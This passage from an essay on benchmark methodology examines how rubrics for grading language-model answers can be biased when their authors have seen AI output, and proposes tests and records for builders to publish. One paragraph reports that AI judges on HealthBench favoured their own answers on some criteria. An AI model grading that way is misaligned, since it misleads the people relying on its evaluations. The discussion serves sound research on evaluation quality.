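Skalnes and colleagues compared HealthBench's expert rubrics with rubrics that three models had written from the questions alone. When they edited answers from GPT-5.6 Terra to satisfy the generated rubrics, the expert scores improved significantly only with Claude Opus 5's rubrics, and the transfer was just 11%. When they edited the answers to fail the generated rubrics, the answers no longer met 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met before. The generated rubrics were therefore much better for detecting damage to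 an answer than for showing how to improve it.

Some of this asymmetry may come from the edits. Edits meant to fail a whole rubric shortened the answers to 42% to 62% of their original length, and a much shorter answer will fail many criteria on any rubric. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers edited for one criterion at a time, which shortened the answers by only about 8%. When the model fixed generated criteria that an answer had initially failed, 82% to 87% of the fixes had no effect on the expert rubric score.

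The study did not compare rubrics by authors who had read AI answers with rubrics by authors who had not, so its results do not measure the effect of exposure, and the following adaptation of its method is a proposal. The builder could take answers from the unseen system and edit them only to meet the criteria that are in the original rubric but not in the blind rubrics. If the edits barely change the scores on the blind rubrics, the extra criteria reward something the blind authors did not ask for. A criterion such as "Ends with a numbered list of next steps" would probably give this result, but so would one for an important point that both blind authors forgot, so experts still have to judge whether the criteria are valid. The builder should also grade a paraphrase of each answer, because any rewriting can change a few verdicts by accident.

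### What common checks miss

Benchmark papers often report that experts agree with the rubric, and PRBench reports 93.9% agreement. Akyürek and colleagues asked experts to mark each criterion "agree" or "disagree" according to whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and to explain their choice briefly. The benchmark's instructions asked the original authors to cover every aspect of a perfect answer, but the 93.9% doesn't measure whether they succeeded, because the experts voted only on criteria already in the rubric.

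In the worked model, omitting two criteria gave system A a 25-point lead, even though reviewers could agree with all eight remaining criteria. To detect such gaps, a reviewer could list the points a good answer needs before opening the rubric, then check which of them the rubric lacks.

*ProfBench* reports a "bias index", which sounds closer to what is needed but measures the judge. For each of three systems, *ProfBench* calculates how much more often the AI judge marks a criterion as met than human experts do:

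$$b_m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(c_i^{\text{judge}}-c_i^{\text{human}}\right)$$

Each $c_i$ is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", and $N$ is the number of criteria. The index is the largest of the three values minus the smallest. If the judge scores one system 3 percentage points too high, another 1 point too high and the third 1 point too low, the index is 4 points. ProfBench reports that its benchmark can run with an index of no more than 1%.

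The judge and the human experts use the same criteria, so the index cannot detect a fault in the criteria. Suppose an author turned a point from one system's answer into a criterion. The judge and the experts would both correctly mark that answer as meeting it, and the difference between them would be zero. The index could therefore be zero even with the full 7-point effect in the blind-rewrite example.

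The judge can still distort a comparison between two rubrics. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that judges favored their own answers more strongly on negative criteria and on some themes, such as communication and emergency referrals. They found comparatively little of this bias on instruction-following criteria. If the original rubric has more negative criteria than the blind ones, a biased judge could create a difference that looks like an effect of exposure. Using a judge from a different model family than any of the compared systems would reduce this risk.

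### What a benchmark should publish

Outsiders can run these tests only if the builder has kept and shared the necessary records. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful starting point, with 45 questions for people who use language models as judges. Several cover how the evaluators selected and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, and whether they changed after the evaluators had tuned the judge. None directly covers whether the rubric authors had seen output from the systems under evaluation.

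A builder could add that information to the answers. The table lists the tests each record allows and the closest question in the framework for each record.

| Record to publish | Tests it allows | Closest question in *LLJ Cards* |
|---|---|---|
| The AI output each author read, from which system and when, with "unknown" as a permitted entry | Choosing the seen and unseen systems before looking at the scores | How did the evaluators select the criteria? |
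| Every version of each rubric, with weights, dates and reasons for changes | Rescoring without later criteria; restoring old wording | Did the criteria change after tuning? |
| Each system's answers and the verdict on every criterion | Checking which systems meet each criterion; regrading on new rubrics | Do the evaluators present non-aggregated results? |
| Two blind rubrics for a random sample of tasks, with a code for each author | The blind-rewrite test and its interval; recall and unmatched-item rate | What do the criteria miss? |

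Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a small pilot before the main evaluation and say it is appropriate to refine the guidelines if the pilot reveals problems. This is sensible, but a pilot also lets authors read AI answers and change their criteria. The builder should therefore name the systems used in the pilot when answering the question about tuning and, if possible, leave them out of the final ranking.

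Publishing everything could let the tasks end up in future training data. Builders who keep some tasks private can give the full records to an outside tester and publish the score differences for every system, with their intervals.
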